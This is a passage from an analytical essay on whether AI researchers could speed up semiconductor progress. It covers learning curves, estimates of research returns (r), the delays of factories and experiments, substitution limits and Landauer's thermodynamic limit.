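Very little of this learning carried over to the next generation. Irwin and Klenow found a substantial effect in only two of the seven cases. Seven firms without production experience entered the market around the time of the 64-kilobit chip, while five established firms left. Better yields can reduce the cost of a given chip only so far. If 90% of a factory's chips already work, eliminating defects can raise output by at most another 11%. Sustained progress requires new generations of chips, which must come from something else if experience with the old generation helps little.

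Their estimates also show that the effects of learning are hard to separate from the effects of time. When they added a steady time trend to the model, the average learning rate fell only from 20% to 18%, but the rate dropped from 18% to 1% for the 1-megabit chip and rose from 19% to 32% for the 4-megabit chip. They had no data on research spending after production began, so some of what they counted as learning may have been research.

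*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, gives production a larger role. It examined foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, from 2004 to 2019. It estimated a similar learning rate of about 22%, but found that experience with one technology also helped a foundry with others. Knowledge also spread across borders, perhaps because designers and equipment suppliers work with foundries in several countries. The study's cost figures also come from a model. If the result is right, production experience contributes to new generations of chips as well as lowering the cost of existing ones, and AI researchers could not fully replace it.

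*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* concludes that the learning curve in chip factories comes from deliberate efforts to raise yields rather than incidentally from volume. Production supplies defective chips, and engineers have to find out what went wrong. If deliberate effort matters, AI engineers could learn more from each batch, up to the limit of the information it contains. Under a strict reading of Wright's law, however, even ten times as many engineers would not speed up learning unless output rose.

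### Demand, investment and a shared schedule

Moore treated yield, the share of chips that work, as an economic choice. In 1965, he observed that packaging a circuit cost so much more than the silicon inside it that manufacturers had no incentive to improve yields further. They had worked to raise them earlier, when yields were extremely low. In 1975, he expected chips to keep growing larger because engineers could keep reducing defects as long as it paid.

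Investment in better chips was profitable for a long time. Faster and cheaper processors led people to buy more computers, and the larger market justified the next round of investment. Chip manufacturing grew from 0.04% of the US economy in 1958 to 0.77% in 1997, according to the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004).

Commercial reasons can also slow progress. The cost of designing an advanced chip rose from under $30 million in 2004 to $270 million in 2014, according to an industry estimate that Flamm cites. Around 2012, several chip design companies complained that the newest node no longer made transistors cheaper. Nvidia and AMD skipped that node and moved to a new one five years after their first graphics chips on the previous node. If demand sets the pace, AI researchers would bring the next node forward only if buyers would pay for new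 factories earlier.

A new node also depends on many companies being ready at once. The printing machines, masks, materials and design software come from different suppliers, and one late component can delay the rest. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, describes how Moore promoted his forecast because Intel could keep to the schedule only if its suppliers did. He and his closest associates set up national and then international roadmaps that gave the whole industry a direction and a pace.

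A shared schedule could keep the doubling time steady even if AI made research much easier, because a supplier gains little by finishing two years before everyone else. But companies can agree on a faster schedule, as they did in the 1990s.

### When the pace changed

For most of the history of chips, research and production both grew as time passed, so the best evidence on what drives progress comes from the few occasions when its pace changed or one firm moved at a different pace from the others.

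One such case is Intel's decline and recovery in manufacturing. In 1985 Intel stopped making memory chips, which had driven its work on new manufacturing technology, and turned its research towards processor design. By 1991 it was introducing new nodes three years later than the leading memory-chip makers. It then adopted a new node every two years while the rest of the industry took three, and by 1997 it had caught up. According to Flamm's dates, Intel made in six years the progress that had taken the leaders nine.

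If progress strictly followed the calendar, two groups of companies would not have moved at such different speeds in the same years. The case is less useful for judging whether research or production drives progress, because leaving the memory business reduced both Intel's manufacturing research and its experience with high-volume chips. Catching up is also easier than leading, since others have already shown that the technology works and suppliers already sell some of the equipment.

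In the mid-1990s, the interval between chip technology nodes fell from three years to two without engineers thinking any faster, and it stayed at two for well over a decade. SEMATECH, a research consortium of US chipmakers, had sponsored a roadmap in the early 1990s explicitly to introduce new technology sooner. Flamm concludes that coordination "apparently succeeded in raising the tempo". Demand for computers and spending on research were also growing, and Flamm does not estimate how much each factor contributed.

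If better coordination allowed the same kinds of engineers to deliver a node a year earlier, then companies had spent part of the old three years waiting for other companies. Faster AI researchers at a single firm would not have removed that delay, but AI researchers working throughout the supply chain might have.

Intel's two-year cycle ended with the node it introduced in 2014, and its next node took almost five years. The organisation behind the international roadmap had released its last official edition in 2012, and Intel and others reportedly withdrew around then. Progress may have slowed because coordination broke down, but the roadmap may equally have lost its purpose because companies could no longer keep to it. Other manufacturers kept advancing, and by 2017 a competitor was making chips that industry observers placed half a node ahead of Intel's. The slowdown came after four decades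 of rising research effort, so a published target and a growing workforce were not enough to keep Intel on a two-year cycle.

The recent AI boom is another case, because demand suddenly grew much faster. Epoch AI's figures add up to about $3.8 billion spent on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, after inflation. Experience with particular chips grew just as quickly. By the middle of 2024, total spending since the start of 2023 on Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200 was nearly 35 times the amount spent in the first quarter of 2023. With a 20% learning rate, that increase would cut the cost by about two-thirds. Yet a dollar spent on these chips bought only 11% more performance than at the start.

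The large gain came with a new design, Nvidia's GB200. In the last quarter of 2024, a dollar spent on it bought 91% more performance than a dollar spent on the older H100 or H200. This fits the view that new generations matter more than experience with old ones, although prices are an imperfect guide to costs. The memory-chip makers that Irwin and Klenow studied faced many competitors and had to lower their prices as costs fell. Nvidia had few competitors and more orders than it could fill, so its costs may have fallen much further than its prices.

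## How fast chip research gets harder

Each new generation of chips has needed more research than the one before. The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of transistors every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Sceptics such as Thorstad cite this figure as evidence that rising difficulty would cancel the gains from faster researchers. But the returns to research, r, estimated from the same data are about 5, far above the threshold of 1.

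### Counting the researchers

Nobody has a head count of chip researchers going back to 1971, so the economists started from spending. According to their 2017 working paper, they collected the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms worldwide, including Intel, Fairchild, Motorola, Texas Instruments and Samsung, and of 11 firms that make equipment for chip factories. They divided each year's total by the average income of male college graduates in the United States that year. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers.

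Dividing research spending by wages keeps a pay rise from counting as extra research. It should also correct for talent, because less able recruits earn less and so add less to the total. The total also includes spending on laboratory equipment, counted as if it had paid for more people.

Many of these firms also do research that has little to do with fitting more transistors on a chip. Semiconductors made up 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but 8% in 2010. The economists therefore tried several ways of counting research spending. Their "narrow" measure scales every firm's research budget by the share of its patents that are for semiconductors. Their "broad" measure does this only for conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, and counts specialised firms' entire research budgets.

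They assumed that transistor counts doubled every two years, rather than measuring progress year by year. That is a growth rate of 35% a year with continuous compounding, or 41% from one year to the next. Research effort grew by 6.8% a year between 1971 and 2014, also with continuous compounding, so it doubled about every ten years. If the growth rate of transistor counts had risen in proportion to the number of researchers, as many economic models assume, the counts would have been doubling every six weeks by 2014.

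The steady doubling therefore depended on a growing workforce, not the constant effort that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had assumed. According to the economists' equation with these figures, a workforce kept at its 1971 size would have produced about ten doublings by 2014 instead of more than twenty-one, and the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to nearly eight.

Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again* concludes that research productivity in chips has been falling exponentially, that this is unsustainable, and that it must be a large part of why computing power now grows more slowly. ("Eroom" is Moore spelled backwards.) This is a fair worry for human researchers, whose number cannot double every ten years forever, but better chips would increase the supply of AI researchers.

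### An eighteenfold rise and a three-millionfold gain

While research effort rose 18-fold, transistor counts rose about three-millionfold. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives the returns to research:

r = 35 / 6.8 ≈ 5

If duplicated work is not a problem (λ = 1), this means a β of 0.2, so each doubling took about 15% more research than the last. Over 21 or 22 doublings, these increases compound to roughly the eighteenfold rise. For r to have been as low as 1, effort would have had to grow three-millionfold as well.

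Bloom and colleagues find that returns diminish less steeply in chips than in the other fields they compare, except by one measure of cotton research, where productivity rose. Their β is 3.4 for the US economy as a whole and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because effort grew quickly, and they think effort grew because better chips are useful almost everywhere.

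The estimate of r depends on whose research counts. In this table, the last column divides 35% by the growth in effort.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Narrow, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| Broad, with the same firms at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
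| Intel alone (narrow) | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The last row mostly reflects Intel's growth as a young company, since Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, but r is still well above 1 in that row.

Other choices matter less. Bloom and colleagues' online appendix (2019) repeats the calculation once with GDP per person in place of graduate pay, and once with pay rising one percentage point a year faster. Effort then grows by 5.6% or 5.8% a year, which puts r at about 6. The appendix also replaces transistor counts with the semiconductor industry's productivity (its output per unit of labour, capital and materials), which gives a β of 0.3 and an r slightly above 3.

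Allowing for duplicated work does not change r, the ratio of λ to β. When the economists set λ to 0.75, research productivity fell by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%, but β shrank in proportion to λ, so r stayed at 5.

### Adjusting r for AI researchers

In a 2025 research note they describe as rough, Davidson and colleagues adjust the historical r to estimate its value when AI systems do the thinking. They start at about 5, lower it to 3, raise it to 6 and settle on roughly 4.

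Their 5 comes from Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), not from dividing 35 by 6.8. Davidson measured progress by computation per dollar, adjusted research spending for consumer prices instead of wages, and used cumulative spending up to each date.

| Period | r | Growth of computation per dollar per year | Growth of cumulative research per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
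| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| Graphics chips only, 2006–2022 | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

Davidson chose the figure for graphics chips as his best guess for the present. It matches the 5 from transistor counts partly by luck, since the two calculations use different measures and different years. A better check is to compare results based on the same spending data. Davidson took his from the economists' narrow series, which gives an r of about 7 for transistor counts, close to his own figure for 1970 to 2008.

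Davidson and colleagues cut r from 5 to 3 because chip research also needs machines, materials and test wafers, which AI researchers would not supply by thinking. They assume that human thought makes up 60% of the inputs, and multiply 5 by 0.6. They give no source for the 60%, but the conclusion does not depend on its exact value, since r would fall to 1 only if thought made up just a fifth of the inputs.

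A more doubtful assumption is that extra thought can keep substituting for missing equipment at the same rate. If it can, doubling thought while everything else stays fixed raises research output by 52% (2^0.6 = 1.52). Since the next doubling of chip performance needs about 15% more research, it takes 76% as long as the last, compared with 57% if all the inputs doubled. If researchers instead soon run out of useful things to do without more test wafers, each further doubling of thought raises output by a smaller percentage. On the other hand, holding everything else fixed understates the gain, because part of the remaining 40% is computing for simulations, which better chips would make cheaper.

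The value of r rises from 3 to 6 because better chips increase AI's research output in two ways. Chips that are twice as good can run twice as many copies of an existing AI researcher, and they let developers use twice as much computation to train the next one. Davidson had estimated that doubling training computation multiplies what an AI system accomplishes per unit of computation by two to four. Using the lower figure, a twofold improvement in chips gives twice as many researchers that are each twice as productive. Research therefore increases fourfold, and r doubles.

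This adjustment is the least secure. Its evidence is about how AI systems improve with training, and none comes from the history of chips. Making a model larger may improve its programming a lot but help less with finding out why a new transistor leaks current. The benefit is also delayed, because developers have to install the new chips and train a new model on them before that model can do any research.

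The final reduction, from 6 to about 4, accounts for easy discoveries running out. An r of 5 already implies that each doubling takes more research than the last, so r falls only if the difficulty rises faster than it used to. The drop from 7.1 before 2008 to 4.3 in the following decade suggests that this has happened. But Davidson and colleagues start with a figure for 2006 to 2022, which already includes much of that drop, so the reduction to 4 is a judgement about the future. They would go somewhat lower still, because experts believe that current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits, though they expect r to stay "comfortably above 1".

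If we leave out the doubtful increase and keep both reductions, r is 2. Doubling times would still shrink, but slowly. With thought at 60% of inputs and no duplication, each doubling would take about 81% as long as the one before. The margin for error would also be much smaller, since r would only have to halve again to reach the threshold.

### Which progress, and whose research

Bloom and colleagues used transistor counts because they are the original and most famous form of Moore's law, but acknowledged that chipmakers had recently turned from speed towards saving energy. The speed of a single program, which limits how fast one AI researcher can think, has grown more slowly than transistor density. Flamm's figures for desktop processors imply that it grew 15% to 23% a year between 2005 and 2016. Dividing this by the 5.4% annual growth in cumulative research over roughly the same years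 gives an r of about 3 to 4, so r stayed well above 1 despite the severe slowdown after 2004.

Recent AI chips have done better. Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years for performance per dollar corresponds to continuous growth of about 40% a year. To get r, we have to divide this by the growth rate of research spending, but it is unclear which rate to use. Davidson reports that research spending grew by 19% a year at Nvidia between 2016 and 2021 and by 17% at ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits. At TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's designs, it grew by only 4% to 5%. Nvidia's figure would give an r of about 2, and TSMC's would give 8 to 10. A new AI chip depends on the research of all three companies, and the years do not match those of Epoch AI's data, so neither result is right. The wide range shows that any estimate of r for AI chips alone is uncertain.

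Company budgets also leave out universities, government laboratories and discoveries in neighbouring fields. Bloom and colleagues reply that outside help would have made chip researchers look more productive over time, whereas they became less so. That is a good argument that research got harder, but r depends on how quickly the missing research grew. If it grew at 6.8% a year, r is still 5, whatever the size of the missing part. If it grew faster, r is lower, but it would have had to grow by roughly 35% a year for four decades to bring r down to 1.

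The missing research matters more when considering what work AI researchers would have to take over. Davidson estimates that annual research spending is about $70 billion to $80 billion on semiconductors and perhaps $400 billion on computing and electronics as a whole. He expects semiconductor research to matter most in the short run, when engineers adapt existing technology to AI, and the broader field to matter more when progress requires an entirely new kind of computer. AI systems working only for chip companies would speed up the adaptation of existing technology much more than the development of a new kind of computer.

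On the other hand, if some of the research done in the 1970s is missing from the records, effort has grown less than 18-fold and r is higher than 5. The economists tried to limit this problem by including firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor.

### Criticisms of the method

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that Bloom et al.'s result depends on what counts as an idea. Researchers became 18 times less productive if each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but about 64,000 times more productive if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. The transistor counts alone cannot show which definition is right.

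The critics also give a hypothetical calculation that removes the eighteenfold rise altogether. Counting only research on semiconductors, as the narrow measure does, cuts the rise to eightfold. If half of that research now goes into other products, such as solar cells and sensors, the rise is fourfold. If the most gifted engineers also moved into software, so that the average chip researcher has a quarter as many ideas as before, effective effort has not risen at all. If older and more bureaucratic companies also make research twice as hard, effective effort has fallen to half its original level. The critics themselves think it implausible that the research needed for each doubling stayed constant, but they wanted to show how fragile the estimate is.

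In a reply printed with the essay, the economists agree that ideas have no natural unit and say this is why they ask only whether exponential growth has become harder to achieve. They also ask whether anyone really believes that as many researchers of equal quality worked on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005.

Neither criticism supports the claim that rising difficulty would stop AI researchers. The calculation of r compares growth in transistor counts with growth in effort, so it doesn't depend on how an idea is defined. If effective effort grew less than the economists thought, r is higher. It would be about 11 if effective effort rose fourfold. If effective effort didn't rise at all, chips did not become harder to improve, which is what Yudkowsky's original series assumed. Some of the proposed corrections also describe people and companies, so they might not apply to AI. For example, copies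 of a talented AI researcher would not leave chip research for a software firm.

A reanalysis on the blog Nintil concluded that no plausible selection of firms gives constant research productivity. It tested whether the trend only reflected Intel, whose budget is far larger than the others in the data, becoming worse at research. This seemed possible because AMD, a rival that spent far less, had recently improved its processors much more. The reanalysis counted only TSMC and the equipment makers, to separate manufacturing from design, and still found that effort had risen about eightfold between 1995 and 2015. That is growth of about 10.5% a year, so if density doubled every two years, r was about 3.3.

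Erdil and colleagues call the ratio of growth rates a "naive" method, suitable for rough estimates. The ratio equals r only once both effort and technology have settled into exponential growth. Chip research only roughly meets that condition, because the growth of spending has slowed since the 1970s. A sudden arrival of AI researchers would violate it, so the ratio measured during that change would not equal r.

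More recent work gives further reason for caution about the data. *Counting Clinical Trials* (2024) found that the apparent decline in the productivity of drug research, one of Thorstad's main examples, came from errors in counting the research. The chip figures rely on a similar count, though this doesn't show that they are wrong. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reviews the wider dispute and notes that critics also blame flawed measurement in other fields, and that some think ideas are getting easier to produce.

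*Below the Surface* (2026) raises a problem specific to chips. Physical limits and rising unit costs both increase the effort that Moore's law requires, and their effects are hard to separate. Cheap AI labor would solve most of the difficulty if each doubling costs more because the problems take more thought, but much less of it if the cause is the expense of experimental equipment.

λ is also uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests, as a conservative estimate, that a hundred times the research effort over a year would speed up progress only about thirtyfold, which implies a λ of about 0.74. But it cites work by Ekerdt and Wu that attributes around half of the apparent duplication to a fall in researchers' average ability, a fall that copies of an AI researcher would avoid. If wages don't reflect this fall, the effective human workforce has also grown less than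 the economists estimated, and the estimate of r is again too low.

In a newer model, from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), growth accelerates if the strengths of all the ways a technology helps to improve itself add up to more than 1. The paper cites chips as a case that falls short when human effort is constant. With a β of 0.2, chips reach 0.8 before AI researchers contribute anything, so feedback from AI has to add only slightly more than 0.2. If duplication is not a problem, a chip that is 10% better would have to raise research output by just over 2%. The paper also notes that these strengths can change, so growth may not keep accelerating.

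*From AGI to ASI* (2026) starts from the same eighteenfold figure and similarly concludes that automated research could far outweigh the rising difficulty, but that it is unclear whether it will.

### Whether the average describes the next doubling

An r of 5 summarises about four decades, but r was not constant in Davidson's figures. Growth in computation per dollar fell from 61% a year before 2008 to 23% in the decade after, partly because research was growing more slowly. If r had stayed at 7.1, the fall in research growth from 8.5% to 5.4% would have reduced progress to about 38% a year, which accounts for somewhat more than half of the slowdown. The rest came from lower returns, as one would expect if the remaining problems were harder than the earlier pattern implied.

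Two periods are weak evidence of a trend, and the figure of 5.2 for graphics chips suggests that the decline may be smaller than it looks. But if r kept falling by the same amount per doubling, it would reach 1 after roughly twenty more doublings of computation per dollar, a millionfold improvement. If thought made up 60% of the inputs, it would take about seventeen doublings.

The cumulative version of r also shows why it matters that AI researchers would run on the chips. Suppose that each year's work now adds 5% to all the chip research ever done, that r is 5, and that AI systems raise the yearly amount tenfold and hold it there. Cumulative research then doubles in two years, which doubles chip performance five times. The first doubling takes less than four months, but the fifth takes about six, because the stock of past research keeps growing while the yearly addition does not. Any one-time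 increase in effort, however large, speeds up progress at first, but progress then slows. The doubling times keep shrinking only if the AI researchers run on each new chip and become more productive, and if their experiments can keep up.

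## Experiments, factories and physical limits

The chips that AI researchers run on today began as laboratory work five or more years ago. TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's designs, now takes five to seven years to develop a new node, build factories for it and bring them to full output. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave this figure in July 2026 on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) and said there were "no shortcuts". Faster thought can shorten only part of that time, because the rest is spent making test wafers, constructing buildings and installing machines.

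### From the laboratory to full output

TSMC's next node, A14, is due in 2028. Its engineers first had to settle on a transistor design, and they chose a second generation of "nanosheet" transistors, which carry current through thin stacked sheets of silicon. Researchers can compare many designs in simulation, but eventually they have to make one. A test wafer goes through hundreds of processing steps over weeks or months, and a researcher who thinks ten times as fast still has to wait that long.

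By July 2026 TSMC was making trial chips that resembled real products, and nearly 90% of its test memories worked. Volume production was still about two years away.

Customers design their products while this work goes on. Design is mostly thought and simulation, so AI researchers could probably shorten it more than any other stage. But a design for a new node has to wait until the manufacturing process is ready. TSMC plans to begin "risk production" (making chips before the process is fully proven) in 2027.

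A factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach mass production, Wei said in April, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan* (2026). TSMC therefore starts building before the process is finished. The market research firm TrendForce reports that TSMC broke ground on its first A14 factory in November 2025, more than a year before risk production. Because construction and research overlap, faster research alone would save little time. If AI researchers had perfected the A14 process on the day construction began, the factory would still not have been built until late 2027 at the earliest. To get chips sooner, TSMC would have had to start building earlier or convert an older factory, as it is now doing with some of its 5-nanometre equipment.

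Installing and adjusting the machines takes time too. TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona factory by April 2026 and expected volume production in the second half of 2027 (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). In October, while the machines were being installed, the company narrowed this to the third quarter, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of that month's earnings call. That is more than a year after the building was finished. Entirely new machines can take longer to adopt. TSMC plans to use the next generation of circuit-printing machines, known as High-NA EUV, only in 2030, when Wei expects them to be mature and cheap enough for mass production.

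Engineers still have to raise yields after production starts. TSMC puts the factories for its newest node in Taiwan because this work needs close contact with its research staff. The 2-nanometre node entered volume production at the end of 2025, and its yields are improving faster than those of the previous node, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). It still brought in only 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 30% for the 3-nanometre node, which had started production three years earlier.

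TSMC expects to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, up from $40.9 billion in 2025. Wei said the 2026 spending would add little to output that year and only slightly more in 2027, TrendForce reports. In the second quarter, capital spending was $15.7 billion, about five times the company's operating expenses, which include research, sales and administration. Most of that capital buys production capacity, so it is a poor guide to the cost of inventing a node. But even if AI made the research free, most of the cost of bringing a node to market would remain.

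TSMC takes five to seven years to develop each node, yet it releases a new one about every three years because it works on at least two at once. With more engineers, human or artificial, it might start nodes more often and shorten the interval between releases. But AI researchers speed up only when they receive the chips they helped to invent, so the feedback loop depends on how long each node takes to develop.

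Many improvements do not need a new node. A new design for an existing factory has to wait for masks, wafers, packaging and testing, but not for construction. These improvements have mattered more for AI chips than new nodes have. A14 will use 25% to 30% less power than the 2-nanometre node at the same speed, which raises efficiency by 10% to 13% a year over three years. Rahman found that the efficiency of AI chips had been rising by 40% a year. If A14 is typical, new nodes account for only about a third of that progress, and design accounts for much of the rest. AI researchers could therefore speed up a large part of chip progress without waiting for new factories, as long as there are better designs to find.

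### A floor under the doubling time

Suppose a generation takes 24 months and doubles the speed of chips. As an illustration, say researchers spend 60% of that time, or 14.4 months, thinking and the other 9.6 months waiting for wafers, machines and buildings. If they think ten times as fast, the thinking takes about 1.4 months and the whole generation takes about 11. Even if they think infinitely fast, the generation still takes 9.6 months.

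If AI researchers kept getting faster, the doubling time of computing speed would therefore shrink towards 9.6 months and level off there, because the parts of the work that don't speed up limit the total gain (Amdahl's law). Growth would be exponential again, but at about 2.4-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold.

Thorstad uses the same arithmetic against the idea of an intelligence explosion. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest cannot, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. He adds that better AI needs energy, mined materials, capital equipment and factories, and finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. He is right that growth cannot be infinite if even one step cannot speed up. But a process ten times as fast would double the speed of chips every ten weeks, so his argument still allows a very large acceleration.

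The minimum time per doubling may change. Historically, each doubling has taken about 15% more research than the last, and some of that research consists of experiments. If companies can run the extra experiments side by side on more equipment, the waiting time stays the same. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, the waiting time grows too. The table gives the length of successive doublings in months, assuming researchers work twice as fast after each one.

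| Assumption | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 6th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All thinking, no waiting | 24 | 13.8 | 7.9 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 9.6 months of waiting each time | 24 | 17.9 | 14.4 | 12.3 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| Waiting starts at 9.6 months and grows 15% per doubling | 24 | 19.3 | 17.4 | 17.3 | 20.1 | 25.6 |

If waiting grows, faster thought at first shortens the doubling time, but by less than a third. The doubling time then lengthens again, and the eighth doubling takes longer than the first. Wei linked the long lead time for new nodes to their growing complexity, which gives some reason to take this case seriously. He did not say how much of that time consists of experiments that have to follow one another, which is what a forecaster would most want to know.

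### When the slowest task sets the pace

Economists frame the same problem as how well one input can replace another. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, consider a superintelligence that becomes infinitely productive at some tasks but cannot improve the others. If every task is essential, total output stays finite, and growth depends on "what is essential but hard to improve".

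Like Hanson, they point out that economic growth has not sped up along with computers, which performed about 10¹¹ times as many operations per second in 2016 as during the Second World War. Power plants had become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits how much more they can improve.

The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. When σ is 1 or more, enough of one input can make up for almost any shortage. When σ is below 1, the scarcest input holds back the total. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such scarce inputs "weak links". They derive a simple formula for the gain when tasks that account for a share s of costs become infinitely productive and nothing else changes:

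gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

They put σ at 0.3 for the US economy. Under the formula, if AI did a third of all work, by value, with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than a fifth. Infinite productivity in software alone, about 2% of the economy, would raise output by less than 1%.

The formula also applies to chip research. The table shows how long a doubling would take if thinking became ten times as plentiful, or unlimited, while everything else stayed fixed. The calculations use an initial doubling time of 24 months and, as Davidson and colleagues assumed, thinking makes up 60% of the inputs.

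| σ | Ten times as much thought | Unlimited thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16.3 months | 16.2 months |
| 0.5 | 11.0 months | 9.6 months |
| 0.75 | 7.5 months | 1.5 months |
| 1 | 6.0 months | no lower limit |

The row for σ = 0.5 gives the same answers as adding up months of thinking and waiting, because at that value the formula describes tasks done one after another. Davidson and colleagues use the assumption in the last row when they adjust r for equipment, so their adjustment leaves no floor. With σ below 1, even a high r cannot sustain the acceleration once equipment becomes the constraint.

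No single σ is likely to fit all of chip research. An engineer can often replace a trial run with a better simulation, but thought cannot replace the final test of a new material. The value of 0.3 comes from the whole economy. It may be too low for chip research, where companies can redesign their experiments, but too high for the final steps of bringing a factory into production.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research as well as production. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, annual growth rises from about 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth explodes and incomes reach infinity around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In both cases, growth explodes only after the last weak links disappear. That order of events is more robust than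 the dates, which deserve little weight because Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary and measured past automation partly by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

### Fast minds and slow instruments

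The formula holds everything except thought fixed, but companies would spend more on equipment if it became the constraint. Yudkowsky worked through this possibility in 2013 as a chain of arguments and replies.

Yudkowsky began with the case against his earlier scenario. Sensors and mechanical tools have improved more slowly than computers. If both trends continued, fast-thinking researchers would spend most of their time waiting for clumsy robotic hands to carry out experiments. Some sciences are already like this. Astronomers depend on a few expensive telescopes, and he thought doubling the speed of every astronomer would just make them "twice as frustrated about telescope time". Progress in mathematics, by contrast, depended almost entirely on how fast people could think.

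He replied that nobody has had much reason to build faster instruments, because human brains were slow too. Once instruments became the constraint, he argued, people would invest in them. As evidence that thought is the usual constraint, he noted that most laboratories shut down overnight so that researchers can sleep, while telescopes and particle accelerators run on tight schedules. By this test, chip manufacturing seems to be limited more by equipment, as astronomy is, since leading factories run day and night. But much of the design work done before manufacturing stops when the engineers go home.

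Yet better instruments take time to build, however much money is spent on them. Yudkowsky compared this delay to the late neutrons in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction grew because this was above 1. But about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared late, as the products of earlier fissions broke down. Without them the average would have been 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived, and it doubled every two minutes. If each neutron had led to 1.0006 immediate ones, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

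Like the reactor's multiplication factor, r measures the strength of the feedback loop, not its speed. A strong loop can still be slow if new chips take years to arrive.

Yudkowsky next replied that a sufficiently capable mind might get around conventional factories. He argued that if it could predict the structure of proteins by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) would probably follow soon. The mind could order custom proteins from existing laboratories and use them to make better tools. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, but molecular factories have not followed, so that breakthrough was clearly not enough by itself. This does not refute Yudkowsky's argument, because he had in mind a superintelligence that would also do the later steps.

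He also thought a fast AI should be pictured as an entire fast-thinking civilisation locked in a box with slow internet access, rather than as a spirit trapped in a statue. The civilisation would draw every possible inference from its data and plan the quickest route to better tools. He granted that it would spend time waiting, but expected the wait to look short from outside.

For chips, there are three practical ways to lower the floor. First, simulation can replace some trial runs, as it already does in circuit design. But its accuracy depends on measurements of the materials, so it helps least with those that engineers know least about, and it uses computing power that could run more AI researchers. Second, researchers can choose their experiments better. Yudkowsky pointed to results in computer science suggesting that a learner that chooses its own questions can learn at a fundamentally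 different rate from one that only sees answers to questions chosen in advance. A team that thinks for a subjective year between two wafer runs should waste fewer of them. Third, AI could speed up the physical work. *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI systems will direct human workers at first and that robots will take over the work later.

Suppose test runs take up half of the 9.6 months of waiting, and better simulation and planning eliminate two-thirds of that testing time. The minimum wait would then fall to 6.4 months. Eliminating all the test runs would still leave 4.8 months of construction and installation. Further reductions would have to come from building faster or from improvements that need no construction.

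### The least energy a calculation can use

Physics limits how many more times chip performance can double, in addition to the waiting that slows each doubling. One limit is the size of transistors, which Thorstad notes are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom in the best circuits. As transistors shrink further, they become harder to make, and quantum effects interfere with their switching.

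Another limit is energy. Erasing one bit of information turns two possible states into one, and the laws of thermodynamics require the eraser to release some heat in exchange. The minimum, known as Landauer's limit, is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can pay for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

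Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses this to estimate how much more efficient chips could become. An operation on two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit number, so it erases at least eight bits. Allowing for intermediate steps, each operation takes about ten erasures, which puts the limit at 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips now perform about 10¹³, which leaves room for about a three-million-fold gain, or between 21 and 22 doublings.

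The estimate depends on how many bits a circuit erases per operation, and ordinary circuits discard many intermediate results. If a practical circuit erased a thousand bits per operation instead of ten, the remaining gain would be 30,000-fold, or about 15 doublings. Engineers would also need a safety margin, because random heat would flip bits in circuits working close to the limit.

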